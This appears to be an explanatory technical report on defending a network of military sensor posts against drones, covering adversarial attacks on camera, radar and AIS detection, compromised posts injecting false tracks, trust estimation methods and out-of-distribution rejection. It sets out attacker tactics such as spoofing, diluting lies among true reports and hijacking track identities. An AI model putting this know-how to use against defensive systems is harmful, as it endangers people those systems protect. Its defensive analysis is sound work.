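The developers can estimate the share of failures with a common cause by attacking both channels in the same trials. In 1,000 trials, they should expect about 10 joint failures if the channels are independent and about 26 if a fifth of failures have a common cause, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In 100 trials, they would expect one or about three, a difference too small to distinguish the two cases. The estimate applies only to the attacks they tried. A real adversary will not choose attacks at random, and one who finds a common cause can use it every time.

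### A test of sensor comparison at sea

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tested cross-checking as a defence, using recordings from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth, England. The boat had a camera, a radar and a receiver for AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Separate neural networks detected contacts in each sensor's data.

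Three checks then adjusted each network's confidence. The first looked for the contact in the other sensors where they should have detected it, and the second tested whether the positions matched. The third compared the size of ship declared over AIS with the size of the radar return, so that a false tanker broadcast would not match the echo from a buoy. Each check added or subtracted a fixed amount:

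$$C_{\text{final}} = C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta_k s_k,$$

where $C_0$ is the network's original confidence, $\delta_k$ the amount for check $k$, and $s_k$ is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The software kept the result between 0 and 1. It showed the operator the new score and did not delete the contact.

Walter and colleagues compared this system with the same networks without checks and, where one applied, with an established defence. The figures below are losses, measured as the mean squared error between the confidence and the truth, so lower is better.

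| Test | No checks | Cross-checks | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | None |
| Small changes across the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Adversarial patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (training on such patches) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | None |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | None |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | None |

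In the study, cross-checking reduced loss by up to 35% for changes across the image, which targeted several inputs at once, and by up to 100% for patches and spoofing. For spoofing, the reduction was 100% with one false contact, but only 20% with three and 29% with five. With three, cross-checking lowered the median confidence in a false contact only from 0.84 to 0.77. A single false contact has no other to confirm it, while several may land close enough together to confirm one another, although the study did not establish that this was the reason.

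Compressing the images as JPEGs, which removes fine detail, reduced the loss by 61% rather than 35%. Walter and colleagues point out that the results of compression varied more and that it can erase small, distant vessels. Even so, the post's developers could use both methods.

The weaker result may be due to how the system processed its data. The software combined the camera, radar and AIS displays into one picture and passed it to three networks of the same design. The attack altered that picture to raise the confidence of the radar and AIS networks together. Although the three sensors were separate, combining their displays gave them a common cause of failure.

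The formula helps explain the perfect score for patches. The patches affected only the camera, so neither radar nor AIS confirmed the false object. If each failed check subtracts 0.3, two failures reduce a confidence of 0.5 to zero. The confidence for a real kayak would also drop to zero if the software wrongly expected the radar to detect it. In the test without an attack, average loss fell by about 30%, but the spread of the errors grew, which suggests that some real contacts ended up with worse scores.

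All the attacks measured in the study created false contacts rather than hiding real ships, so the results provide little evidence about whether the checks would help the post find a drone that one sensor had missed. The checks also nearly tripled the processing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. The post could accept that delay for a drone, but it might be too long for a missile.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

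Researchers have been defeating sensor fusion for several years. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) traces the physical attacks to 2021, when a team used 3D-printed objects to evade every camera-LiDAR detector it tested. In 2022, other researchers deceived eight widely used perception algorithms, including ones that fused camera and LiDAR data, by spoofing the LiDAR alone. By 2024, researchers could attack camera, LiDAR and radar together with a single object. Such work is still a small part of the field. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most targeted one sensor and that few tests took place in the real world.

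The more recent results depend heavily on the detector. When Cui and colleagues adapted the 2021 method to two newer fusion detectors, it hid the cone in 73% of cases on the first and only 3% on the second. Their own method, which changes colour and shape together, succeeded in 100% of cases on the first and 81% on the second. Changing colour alone worked in only 23% of cases on the second detector, and most of the improvement there came from moving parts of the surface by up to 10 centimetres.

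Those figures are for an attacker who has complete knowledge of the detector, and nobody has built the altered cone. The tests that varied distance covered only 5 to 10 metres. A quadcopter is much farther from the post's sensors for most of its approach, and reshaping its surface by 10 centimetres could stop it from flying.

An attacker can also make two sensors agree about an object that does not exist. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) added matching false images and false laser returns to 400 recorded road scenes. The perception software accepted the phantom in 342 of them (85.5%). It accepted 88% of phantom cars and 83% of phantom pedestrians.

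The result shows that two sensors can agree and still be wrong, but it probably overstates the danger to a system like the post's. Khan and Hasan edited the recordings rather than deceiving physical sensors. They targeted early fusion, which combines sensor data before detection, rather than a system that compares the results of separate detectors. The software also used PointPillars, a detector originally designed for laser scans alone, so the success rate does not show how much the false image contributed.

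Outside a simulation, the attacker would need to know how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other and deliver both false signals within about a tenth of a second. The attacker would also need a surface on which to project the false image, such as a road, but an approaching drone usually has only sky behind it.

An adversary facing the post may find it easier to fly a real object. A cheap, unarmed drone with a small heater and a radio transmitter would give the radar, camera and receiver consistent readings. It would correctly pass the cross-modal check, because there is a drone at that position. The officer would still not know whether it was armed or was there to distract from another drone.

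## Accepting tracks from other nodes

A post that controls both a radar and a camera can compare their readings. But when post 1 receives a track from post 4, it gets only a position, a speed, a label and a signature. The signature shows that post 4 sent the track and that nobody changed it on the way, and attestation can show which software post 4 started. Post 1 still has to decide whether the drone exists, mostly from what other posts report about the same airspace.

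### Ship and aircraft broadcasts

Military data links encrypt their messages, and a unit needs the current keys to take part. But ships broadcast their identity and position over AIS, and aircraft do the same over ADS-B, without encryption or signatures. A receiver therefore cannot tell from the message alone whether it came from the ship or aircraft it names.

An honest crew may broadcast a false position, because a ship's AIS set transmits whatever position its satellite receiver supplies. Spoofing the receiver therefore misinforms everyone who receives the ship's broadcasts. Il Nautilus' *I Paesi europei avvertono gli armatori della flotta ombra* (2026) explains that in the Baltic this produces clusters of ships that seem to share one position, often on land. In a joint letter, fourteen coastal states blamed Russia for the interference and warned that all ships were at risk. Signing the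 broadcasts would not have helped, because each ship would have signed the wrong position.

Other crews falsify their positions deliberately. The Insider's *Танкеры «теневого флота» в Черном море массово подделывают данные о своем местоположении*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes the findings of Ollie Ballinger, who tracks ships at University College London. At least 12 sanctioned tankers broadcast a frozen false position while travelling hundreds of kilometres. Six that he monitored appeared in two places at once. On 27 August the tanker Pirop appeared both near the Bosphorus and off the Turkish coast about 800 kilometres away. Signing messages would not prevent such false reports, but two signed messages that put one ship in both places at once would prove that somebody with its key had lied.

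The cause of an erratic track is sometimes unclear. The Insider's *Russian electronic warfare disrupts navigation on one of its own "shadow fleet" tankers* reports that the tanker Pate's track began to jump after the ship entered the Baltic in June 2026. An independent analyst suspected navigation interference, but he considered it unusual that the ship's data had still not recovered a day after he pointed out the jumps.

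*British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia’s shadow fleet* (Ruitenberg, 2025) describes an operation that uses sensor data to work out when suspicious vessels approach areas of interest in the Baltic. Software for this kind of work should check a broadcast position by looking for a radar echo of the right size at that spot. It can use an unsigned report to name an existing radar track or point a camera, but it should not create a confirmed track from that report alone.

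### Averages that a liar can move

A compromised node is harder to deal with because its messages pass every cryptographic check. Suppose all seven posts estimate the altitude of the same drone, and two of them are compromised and send false values. In metres, the reports are 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 160 and 160. The mean is 117.4, which is higher than any report from the five uncompromised posts. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is 101.

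The median resists lies because it depends on the order of the reports, not on how extreme they are. If the liars had reported 16,000 metres, the median would still be 101. As long as liars are a minority, the median falls between the lowest and highest honest reports. When everyone is honest, the median is less precise than the mean. With normally distributed errors and many posts, it needs about 57% more reports to be equally accurate.

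Post 1 can recover most of that precision by using the median only to find outliers. If an honest report has a standard deviation of 10 metres, a report of 160 is almost six standard deviations from the median. Dropping every report more than three standard deviations away and averaging the rest gives 100.4 metres. Two false reports of 125 would pass this test, but would raise the average only to 107.

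Many fusion systems do not treat reports equally. They give more weight to precise ones, using

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the report from post $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. This is the best way to combine honest, independent reports, but the sender usually supplies the variance. If an honest post reports 100 metres with a variance of 100 and a liar reports 160 with a variance of 1, the liar receives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99% of the weight, and the result is 159.4 metres. Even against six honest posts the liar would have 94% of the weight. The fused track would also look very reliable, with a standard deviation of about one metre.

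Post 1 should therefore set a minimum variance for each kind of sensor. If post 4's radar cannot measure altitude to better than 10 metres at this distance, post 1 should treat any claimed variance below 100 as 100. The lying post then has no more influence than any other, and with six honest posts the weighted mean falls to 108.6 metres. The median can deal with the remaining error.

Ghods and Doostmohammadian also limit the effect of outlying data, but in their method each agent caps the effect of its own measurement before averaging its estimate with those of its neighbours. This protects the network when an agent's sensor is deceived but its software is uncompromised. An agent whose software is under hostile control could skip the cap, so its neighbours must limit what they accept from it.

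### Counting the same echo twice

A median of seven reports is useful only if each of the seven posts made its own observation. Suppose post 4 sends a track to posts 2, 3 and 5, and each merges it into its own picture and passes it on. Post 1 may then receive four reports of a drone that only post 4 claims to have seen, so a false track from one post would appear to be confirmed by a majority of the seven.

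Double counting makes a track look more accurate than it is, even when every node reports honestly. Two independent reports, each with a variance of 100 m², combine into an estimate with a variance of 50 m². If both came from the same radar echo, the second adds no information and the true variance is still 100 m². Software that counted the same echo ten times as independent reports would calculate a standard deviation of 3.2 metres when the real figure was 10, and it might then reject a correct measurement as an outlier.

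*Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated road network, where a vehicle received reports from roadside sensors. On a detection accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the vehicle scored 0.60 alone and 0.86 when it combined independent reports using ordinary fusion. When the reports shared much of their information, ordinary fusion scored only 0.62, barely better than the vehicle alone. A method that allowed for shared information scored 0.90 with independent reports and 0.86 with overlapping ones.

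One such method is covariance intersection, which combines two variances as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_a^2} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_b^2},$$

with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. For two reports with a variance of 100, the answer is 100 whatever the value of $\omega$, so repeating a report never makes it look more precise. However, the software normally chooses the $\omega$ that gives the smallest variance. With one variance of 1 and another of 100, that choice gives the liar all the weight, which is even worse than 99%. The minimum variance has to come first.

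The more direct remedy is for each track to carry a source record, which should list the observations behind the track with the post, sensor and time of each. The post that made each observation should sign it. Post 1 can then discard duplicates and count the posts that observed the drone instead of those that passed on the message. The signatures stop a compromised post from inventing an observation and attributing it to post 3.

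### How many liars a network can tolerate

Voting works only while posts sending accurate reports outnumber those sending false ones. A network needs at least $2f + 1$ posts to outvote $f$ false reports, so a network of seven posts can tolerate three false reports.

A stricter limit applies when posts must agree among themselves and a liar can tell each of them something different. Suppose there are only three posts, and post 3 tells post 1 that a drone is coming but tells post 2 that the sky is clear. When posts 1 and 2 compare messages, post 1 cannot tell whether post 3 lied or post 2 is misquoting it. Computer scientists proved in the early 1980s that, without signatures, guaranteed agreement despite $f$ liars takes at least $3f + 1$ participants, so seven posts can tolerate only two liars. Signatures remove this limit because post 2 can show post 1 exactly what post 3 signed, but the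 posts still need an honest majority when they vote on whether the drone exists.

Both formulas assume that every participant knows something about the question. In a sensor network, a post behind a hill has no evidence about a drone on the other side. If only posts 3, 4 and 5 can see that piece of sky and two of them are compromised, those two win the vote even though five of the seven posts are honest. The number of compromised posts the network can tolerate therefore depends on how many posts can see the object. If five can see it, the honest posts can outvote two compromised ones, and if three can, they can outvote one. If only two can, post 1 can notice a disagreement but has no majority to settle it. An adversary can choose where to put a false track, and will prefer a place that few honest posts can see.

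Honest nodes can sometimes do without a majority if they have evidence from outside the messages. Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, tested this with eight small robots that had to agree on a direction. Five were honest, and the other three each pretended to be three robots, so there were nine malicious identities and five honest ones. The honest robots examined the physical radio signal carrying each message, which can reveal that several supposed senders share one transmitter.

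A single observation of the signal is weak evidence, so each robot collected a series of trust scores between 0 and 1 for every link. It accepted a link only when it was confident that the link's true average score was above one-half. The statistical method lets a robot check after every new score without raising its overall risk of wrongly accepting a bad link. Across 35 trials, the method never accepted a malicious link. An earlier method, given the same recorded scores, accepted an average of 70 malicious messages per trial before it blocked the attackers, and the robots agreed on an unsafe direction in every trial.

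The new method initially treats every link as untrusted, and it needed about 40 scores per link to accept every honest one. If each link received one score a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 800 metres in that time. The radio evidence also would not reveal an adversary who had taken over post 4's software, because the messages would still come from post 4's own transmitter in its usual place. Kaminsky and colleagues require a detector that does better than chance, and for a captured post that detector would have to use other evidence, such as what neighbouring posts see.

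### Estimating trust with MATE

Hallyburton and Pajic designed their multi-agent trust estimator, MATE, to use this kind of evidence. It keeps an estimate of how far to trust each node and another of how far to believe in each track. A central computer, which they assume is honest, receives each node's position, tracks and field of view. In the seven-post network, each post could do the central computer's job for itself.

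As in the comparison of sensors, a node's failure to report an object counts as evidence only if the node could have detected it. In the experiments, each node worked out its field of view from its own laser scans. The farthest return in each direction shows how far the sensor can see before something blocks it.

MATE describes trust with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ for favourable evidence and $\beta$ for unfavourable. The estimated trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each new piece of evidence has a value $v$ between 0 (contradiction) and 1 (agreement) and a confidence $c$, and changes the parameters by

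$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + cv, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + b\,c(1-v).$$

The factor $b$ makes clearly negative evidence count for more, so that a node loses trust faster than it gains it.

Suppose every post starts with $\alpha$ = 8 and $\beta$ = 2, a trust of 0.80, and post 4 reports a new drone. The track starts at $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a belief of 0.50. Post 4's report supports the track with a confidence of 0.80. Posts 2, 3 and 5 have a clear view and detect nothing, so each contradicts the track with the same confidence. With $b$ = 1 for tracks, the track then has $\alpha$ = 1.8 and $\beta$ = 3.4, and belief in it falls to 0.35.

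MATE then updates its trust in post 4, which supported a doubtful track. The value of this evidence is the belief in the track, 0.35, and its confidence is 0.96, lowered slightly for the remaining uncertainty. With $b$ = 5 for posts, trust in post 4 falls from 0.80 to 0.62 in one round, so its next report about any object will carry less weight. Between rounds, the estimates drift back towards their starting values, so old evidence gradually matters less.

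The fusion software multiplies the tracker's gain by a power of the sender's estimated trust, so reports from a distrusted post move a track less. It also flags tracks with low trust but keeps them internally, because it uses them to continue to estimate trust in the posts that reported them.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, at city intersections with four nodes, some on vehicles and some on fixed structures. They generated hundreds of attacked versions of the scenes to tune the method, then examined three cases in detail. They measured error in the shared picture with a score that combines position errors, missing objects and extra objects.

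| Case | Effect without MATE | Result with MATE |
|---|---|---|
| One node adds false objects that stay still | The false objects enter the shared picture | 94% less attack-related error |
| Two of the four nodes add false objects that wander | The compromised nodes' own error rises from about 1.2 to over 7 | 76% less error on average |
| One node hides two real objects | Little change, because other nodes still report them | MATE quickly distrusts the node |

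With two of the four nodes compromised, the honest nodes had no majority, so the result in the second case looks better than voting should allow. This is probably because the compromised nodes did not support each other's false objects. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers could do so, and that such a false object is much harder to identify unless strongly trusted nodes contradict it. They did not test nodes that lie about their field of view. A compromised post 4 could leave a real drone out of its reports by falsely indicating that the drone was outside its field of view.

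### Many true reports and one lie

MATE gives each node one trust estimate for everything it reports, which an adversary can exploit by lying rarely. Suppose post 4 correctly reports 20 real objects in every round and invents one drone. If $b = 5$, each round adds about 20 to $\alpha$ for the true reports and about 5 to $\beta$ for the lie. Over time, post 4's trust approaches 20/(20 + 5) = 80%, which is where it started. Watching for longer does not help, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep growing in the same ratio.

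Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, call this the dilution of evidence across objects. Their remedy, the selective trust estimator, keeps MATE's general estimate but adds a separate one for a particular node's reports about a particular object. The 20 true reports don't affect post 4's separate estimate for the invented drone. If that estimate also starts at 8 and 2 and gains 5 units of negative evidence a round, it falls below 10% after 15 rounds.

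Keeping a record for every pair of node and object would produce many false alarms, since honest sensors also make mistakes. The method therefore proceeds in stages:

1. A CUSUM test looks for pairs in which a node repeatedly fails to report an object that it should see, or repeatedly reports one that nobody else supports. It considers only objects close to at least one node, because most honest errors concern distant ones.
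2. For each pair that the test selects, the method estimates from the other nodes' reports the probability $q$ that the object exists. It leaves out the node under assessment, including that node's past influence on how far the others are trusted.
3. It compares the node's report with $q$. With $d$ = 1 if the node reports the object and 0 if it does not, the agreement is $v = dq + (1-d)(1-q)$, and the evidence has a weight proportional to $|2q-1|$. If the others are evenly divided, $q$ is 0.5 and the weight is zero.
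4. It adds the contradictions that it stored while the CUSUM test was still running, so it does not have to start collecting evidence again.
5. The node's final trust cannot exceed its lowest score for any object under assessment.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving scenes with three to five connected vehicles. They built 688 cases, 341 that hid real objects and 347 that added false ones. Each case began with ten frames without an attack, and then one vehicle sent false data for ten frames. The table gives the results for false data about a single object when the vehicles exchanged finished lists of objects, as the seven posts do.

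| Lie and method | Liars flagged | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden object, MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hidden object, selective estimator | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| False object, MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| False object, selective estimator | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE was hardly more likely to flag a vehicle that invented an object than an honest one. Quadrupling the extra weight on negative evidence did not solve the problem, because it raised the share flagged to 36% for vehicles that invented objects and to 32% for honest ones.

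The reference $q$ had to exclude the suspect vehicle's own reports. When Liu and colleagues included them, detection at the same threshold fell from 90% to 6% for hidden objects and from 100% to zero for false ones. Lowering the threshold could restore detection, but only with more false alarms than the full method.

The method scored perfectly on false objects when only one vehicle lied, at least two honest vehicles had a clear view of every false object throughout the attack, and the lying lasted ten frames. When the lying lasted five frames, the method flagged only 1.2% of the vehicles that added an object, but 75% of those that hid one. The trust scores already separated liars from honest vehicles fairly well after five frames, so much of this failure comes from where the alarm threshold was set. An attacker who keeps switching to a new false object also spreads the evidence over many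 records.

Results were more mixed when the vehicles shared data from inside their neural networks instead of finished lists. The selective estimator flagged 88% of vehicles that used the stronger of two methods to add a false object, compared with 34% for MATE. When vehicles used one method of hiding an object, the selective estimator flagged 86% of them, compared with 91% for LUCIA, a rival that looks for disagreement in the internal data. But LUCIA also flagged over a quarter of vehicles before any attack had begun.

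If each of six honest posts has an independent 5.6% chance of being flagged, at least one will be flagged 29% of the time. Automatically cutting off flagged posts would therefore often remove an honest observer. Post 1 should instead give a flagged post's tracks less weight and ask for another look at the disputed object.

### When only one post can see the drone

None of these methods can decide between two equally trusted posts that contradict each other. The problem is worse when only post 4 has a view. As with a track that only one sensor supports, post 1 should keep post 4's track, mark it as unconfirmed and try to check it with another sensor.

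Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao (2026), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization*, studied what to do when the only agent that has found a target turns out to be compromised. Once a monitor detects the compromise, the software looks back through that agent's measurements for the last moment when they still matched the tracker's estimate. It then discards the later data and draws a circle around the last trusted position, with radius

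$$R = R_0 + v_{\max}t,$$

where $R_0$ is the uncertainty at that moment, $v_{\max}$ the target's highest possible speed and $t$ the time since then. The remaining agents search inside the circle. If the last trusted position was accurate to 50 metres and is 15 seconds old, a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second must be within 350 metres of it.

The posts cannot move, but they could turn their cameras towards the circle or send a patrol drone. The results come from a simulation with four agents, two of which could not be compromised. Adhikari and colleagues also assumed that the monitor never flags a healthy agent, which the trust estimators above do regularly. A slow deception may also match the tracker's estimate long after it has begun, which would put the circle in the wrong place.

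### A false track that takes over an identity

An adversary may gain more from changing a real object's label than from adding a false object. Calatrava and colleagues showed in 2026 that a false track can take over a real target's identity while no honest node can see the target. They simulated three nodes tracking two real objects, with an attacker controlling one node. While one target was out of the honest nodes' view, the network could attach its label only to the false track. The label later moved to the other real object. When the original target came back into view, the network treated it as a new arrival.

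At a base, this could put a friendly drone's label on a hostile one and mislead whoever decides whether to fire. The positions on the screen could be accurate again by then, so checking that an object exists at each position would not reveal the switch.

The network was vulnerable because it matched tracks mainly by how close together they were and did not check whether their motion was plausible. The takeover therefore succeeded even when the false track made an impossible jump. A motion check would catch that version, but the takeover also succeeded in a second version, where the false track moved smoothly. The attack left other traces. The shared picture temporarily showed too few objects in the version with the jump and too many in the smooth one, and an unknown object appeared near where a known one had gone out of sight.

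The nodes also had no information about one another's surroundings, so they could not check whether the sender could see what it reported. The seven posts, however, do not move, so engineers can survey their positions and give each post a map of what the others can see. Post 1 should use this map, rather than post 4's own statement, to determine whether post 4 has a line of sight to the reported drone. The same calculation exposes a post that falsely reports that a hangar is blocking its view. Post 4 should also send the signed observation behind the track, so that post 1 can check whether any other post with a view of the same spot detected the object.

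When only one post can still see an object, Post 1 can also keep the track but should change its identity label to unconfirmed. A drone flying at 20 metres per second could be anywhere within 600 metres of its last confirmed position after a 30-second gap. If the other posts then see three drones inside that circle, they cannot tell from position alone which is the original. Post 1 should restore the label only when a post other than the one that maintained the track provides new evidence of identity, such as a coded reply, a known radio signal or a clear image.

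This rule will cause problems with the defenders' own drones, most of which are too small to carry equipment for coded replies. A patrol drone that passes behind a hill ten times a day will become an unknown object ten times. The base can reduce the number of unknown objects by planning patrol routes that stay in view of at least two posts, or by having returning drones pass a fixed point where a camera can identify them.

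## Rejecting inputs the model was not trained for

A classifier at one of the posts labels each shared track, and it can choose only among the classes in its training data. If it was trained on quadcopters, fixed-wing drones and birds, it will label a weather balloon as one of the three. Developers can add a test that rejects inputs unlike its training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs, and reports them as "unknown".

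### Why confidence is a poor warning

A classifier calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each known class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier's probabilities add up to 1 even when an object fits every class badly. Suppose a quadcopter gets raw scores of 12, 9 and 8 for the three classes, and a balloon gets 4, 1 and 0. The balloon fits all three classes much worse, but the gaps between its scores are the same, so the classifier labels both objects "quadcopter" with 94% confidence.

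A model's confidence can even rise as objects become less like those it was trained on. In a typical network, the raw scores grow roughly in proportion to the strength of the features, the numbers the network extracts from the image. If the features become five times as strong, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 10, 5 and 0, and confidence rises from 67% to 99%.

Unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones are the hardest to reject. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier on photographs of birds. The classifier accepted 16.3% of the images of unknown species as known, and 44.2% of the unknown-species images to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

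An object detector may also ignore an unfamiliar object altogether, because it is trained to treat everything outside its classes as background (*FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025). Rejection scores cannot help then, since there is no detection to score.

### Four rejection scores

The simplest score is the highest class probability. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) applies it to radar images in the form

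$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting that softens the probabilities. The system releases its answer if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. This relies on unknown objects getting low probabilities, which the balloon did not.

The energy score, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced, keeps the overall size of the raw scores:

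$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}.$$

With $T$ = 1, the quadcopter has an energy of −12.1 and the balloon −4.1. A higher energy means a less familiar input, so a threshold of −8 would separate them. But an unfamiliar object with very strong features can also have low energy and would then pass as familiar.

A distance score compares the features with those of the training images. For each class, developers calculate the average features $\mu_k$ and their covariance $\Sigma_k$. The distance of a new input with features $f$ is

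$$d_k = \sqrt{(f-\mu_k)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (f-\mu_k)}.$$

This distance is the square root of the quantity in the innovation test, with features in place of measurements. If one feature averages 5 for quadcopters with a standard deviation of 1, an object with a value of 15 is ten standard deviations from the average, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

Developers can also train several copies of the classifier from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. With $M$ copies, average probabilities $\bar p$, and $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ as the uncertainty of one answer, the disagreement is

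$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If one copy gives 90% for quadcopter and 10% for bird and another gives the reverse, $D$ is 0.53. If both give 50% for each, $D$ is zero because their outputs match, even though each is uncertain. $D$ can also be low when copies trained on the same images make the same mistake. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses a version that takes less computation, comparing one classifier's outputs for an image with its outputs for mirrored and cropped versions of that image.

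None of these scores is best for every kind of unfamiliar input. The 2020 energy experiments used thresholds that accepted 95% of known images. On a collection of scene photographs, the distance score wrongly accepted 69% of the images and the energy score 40%. On another collection, the distance score wrongly accepted 15% and the energy score 53%.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using known images held out of training. Gursoy and Mansard flag any input that scores above the 95th percentile of these images, so about 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 1% requires more data, because the threshold would depend on only the three highest-scoring images in a held-out set of 300, compared with 50 in a set of 5,000.

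*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets each class's limit on the distance score at the mean distance plus three standard deviations. If the distances are normally distributed, this limit rejects about 0.1% of known drones. With other distributions it could reject up to 10%, so developers should count the rejections on held-out data.

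A threshold may also stop working when the surroundings change. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026), a study of detecting drones by sound, fixes its thresholds using one set of background recordings, then measures false alarms on others. The post's developers could similarly set a threshold using summer images and test it on winter ones.

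### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to produce a list of possible classes with a guaranteed chance of including the correct one. Suppose the developers have 999 held-out images and want a 95% guarantee:

1. For each image, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
2. Sort the results and take the 950th smallest, $q$. In general, for $n$ images and an error rate of $\alpha$, this is number $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
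3. For a new image, list every class for which 1 minus its probability is at most $q$.

The new image's result for its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the list includes the correct class for at least 950 of those places. A list might be "quadcopter" alone or "quadcopter or bird". The longer list shows the officer that the classifier cannot distinguish between the two.

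The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 95% of the objects are birds, the method could include the correct class for 99% of birds but only 19% of drones and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also does not cover a balloon, because the model was not trained on that class and cannot include it in the list. Developers can use the same ranking to reject unfamiliar inputs, for example by rejecting any input whose score would be among the ten strangest of the 1,000. This limits false alarms on familiar inputs to 1%, but does not guarantee that the test will catch any unfamiliar ones.

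All of this assumes that the held-out and new images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A change of season can violate this assumption, and an adversary violates it deliberately by choosing an input for its effect on the classifier. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the resulting list of classes can be far too certain or omit the correct class, or it can be so long that it is useless.

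Developers can include attacked images in the held-out data. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that the guarantee then holds if the same kind of attack affects the held-out and new images in the same way. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also finds that suitably altered held-out images make the method more robust. But developers have to guess the attack, and an adversary can choose a different one.

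### New objects, new conditions and decoys

| Input | Example at the post | Desired response | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | A drone type that appeared after training | Report "unknown" | The label of a similar known type |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A known quadcopter in the first snow, or seen through a replacement camera | Recognise it anyway | Rejection, or the wrong label |
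| Deceptive input | A decoy shaped like a real aircraft | Check it with other sensors | Acceptance as familiar |

*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 157,674 satellite, aerial and infrared images that lets researchers test models on new objects and new conditions separately. One part has 94 known classes, 47 unknown classes that resemble them and 48 that are clearly different. Other parts show the same classes from different heights or with different sensors. Radar images also change with viewing angle. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses radar images of familiar vehicles taken from a steeper angle, which shortens their shadows.

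A single high rejection score may come from a new type of drone or from a change in the weather or the camera, but the pattern of rejections can help distinguish them. If the post normally rejects 1% of objects and one morning rejects 30%, including the base's own drones, the weather or the camera has probably changed. If it repeatedly rejects the same kind of object while recognising everything else, a new drone type is more likely.

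Decoys are harder to reject because they may look familiar to the model. If an inflatable aircraft produces the same image as a real one, every score computed from that image will be the same for both. A threshold that accepts 99% of real aircraft will also accept 99% of these decoys, and one that rejects half the decoys will also reject half the real aircraft. A drone with a backdoor trigger may also be accepted, because the classifier learned to treat the trigger as familiar.

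Theorists have reached a more general version of this conclusion. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that every method will make some errors when known and unknown inputs overlap, and shows that learning to separate them is sometimes impossible even when they do not. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also proves that learning to do this is impossible in several settings, but finds conditions that make it possible and argues that some practical problems meet them. For the post's developers, this means a good test result on 20 unknown drone types does not guarantee a good result on another unknown type.

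### Experiments with drones and military targets

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) tested rejection on simulated radar data in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*. Their simulated receiver picks up mobile-phone signals reflected by a drone, whose spinning rotors change the signals' frequency in a regular pattern. In the main test, the classifier was trained on two types of quadcopter, a fixed-wing drone and birds. The unknown objects it had to reject were a racing drone and a six-rotor drone.

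The researchers used AUROC to measure how often an unknown drone scored as less familiar than a known target. Guessing would give 50%. Across their experiments, AUROC ranged from 24.5% to 63%, even though some classifiers labelled more than 90% of known targets correctly. The lowest figure came from the researchers' own method when the racing drone was the only unknown type. In that test, the drone usually scored as more familiar than the known targets.

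Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on whether the software can sort unknown drones into types. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.92 to 0.97 with two unknown types, but 0.54 with three. They attribute the lower score to overlapping rotor frequencies. The post could sort only the drones it had already rejected, so good sorting would not make up for failing to reject unknown drones.

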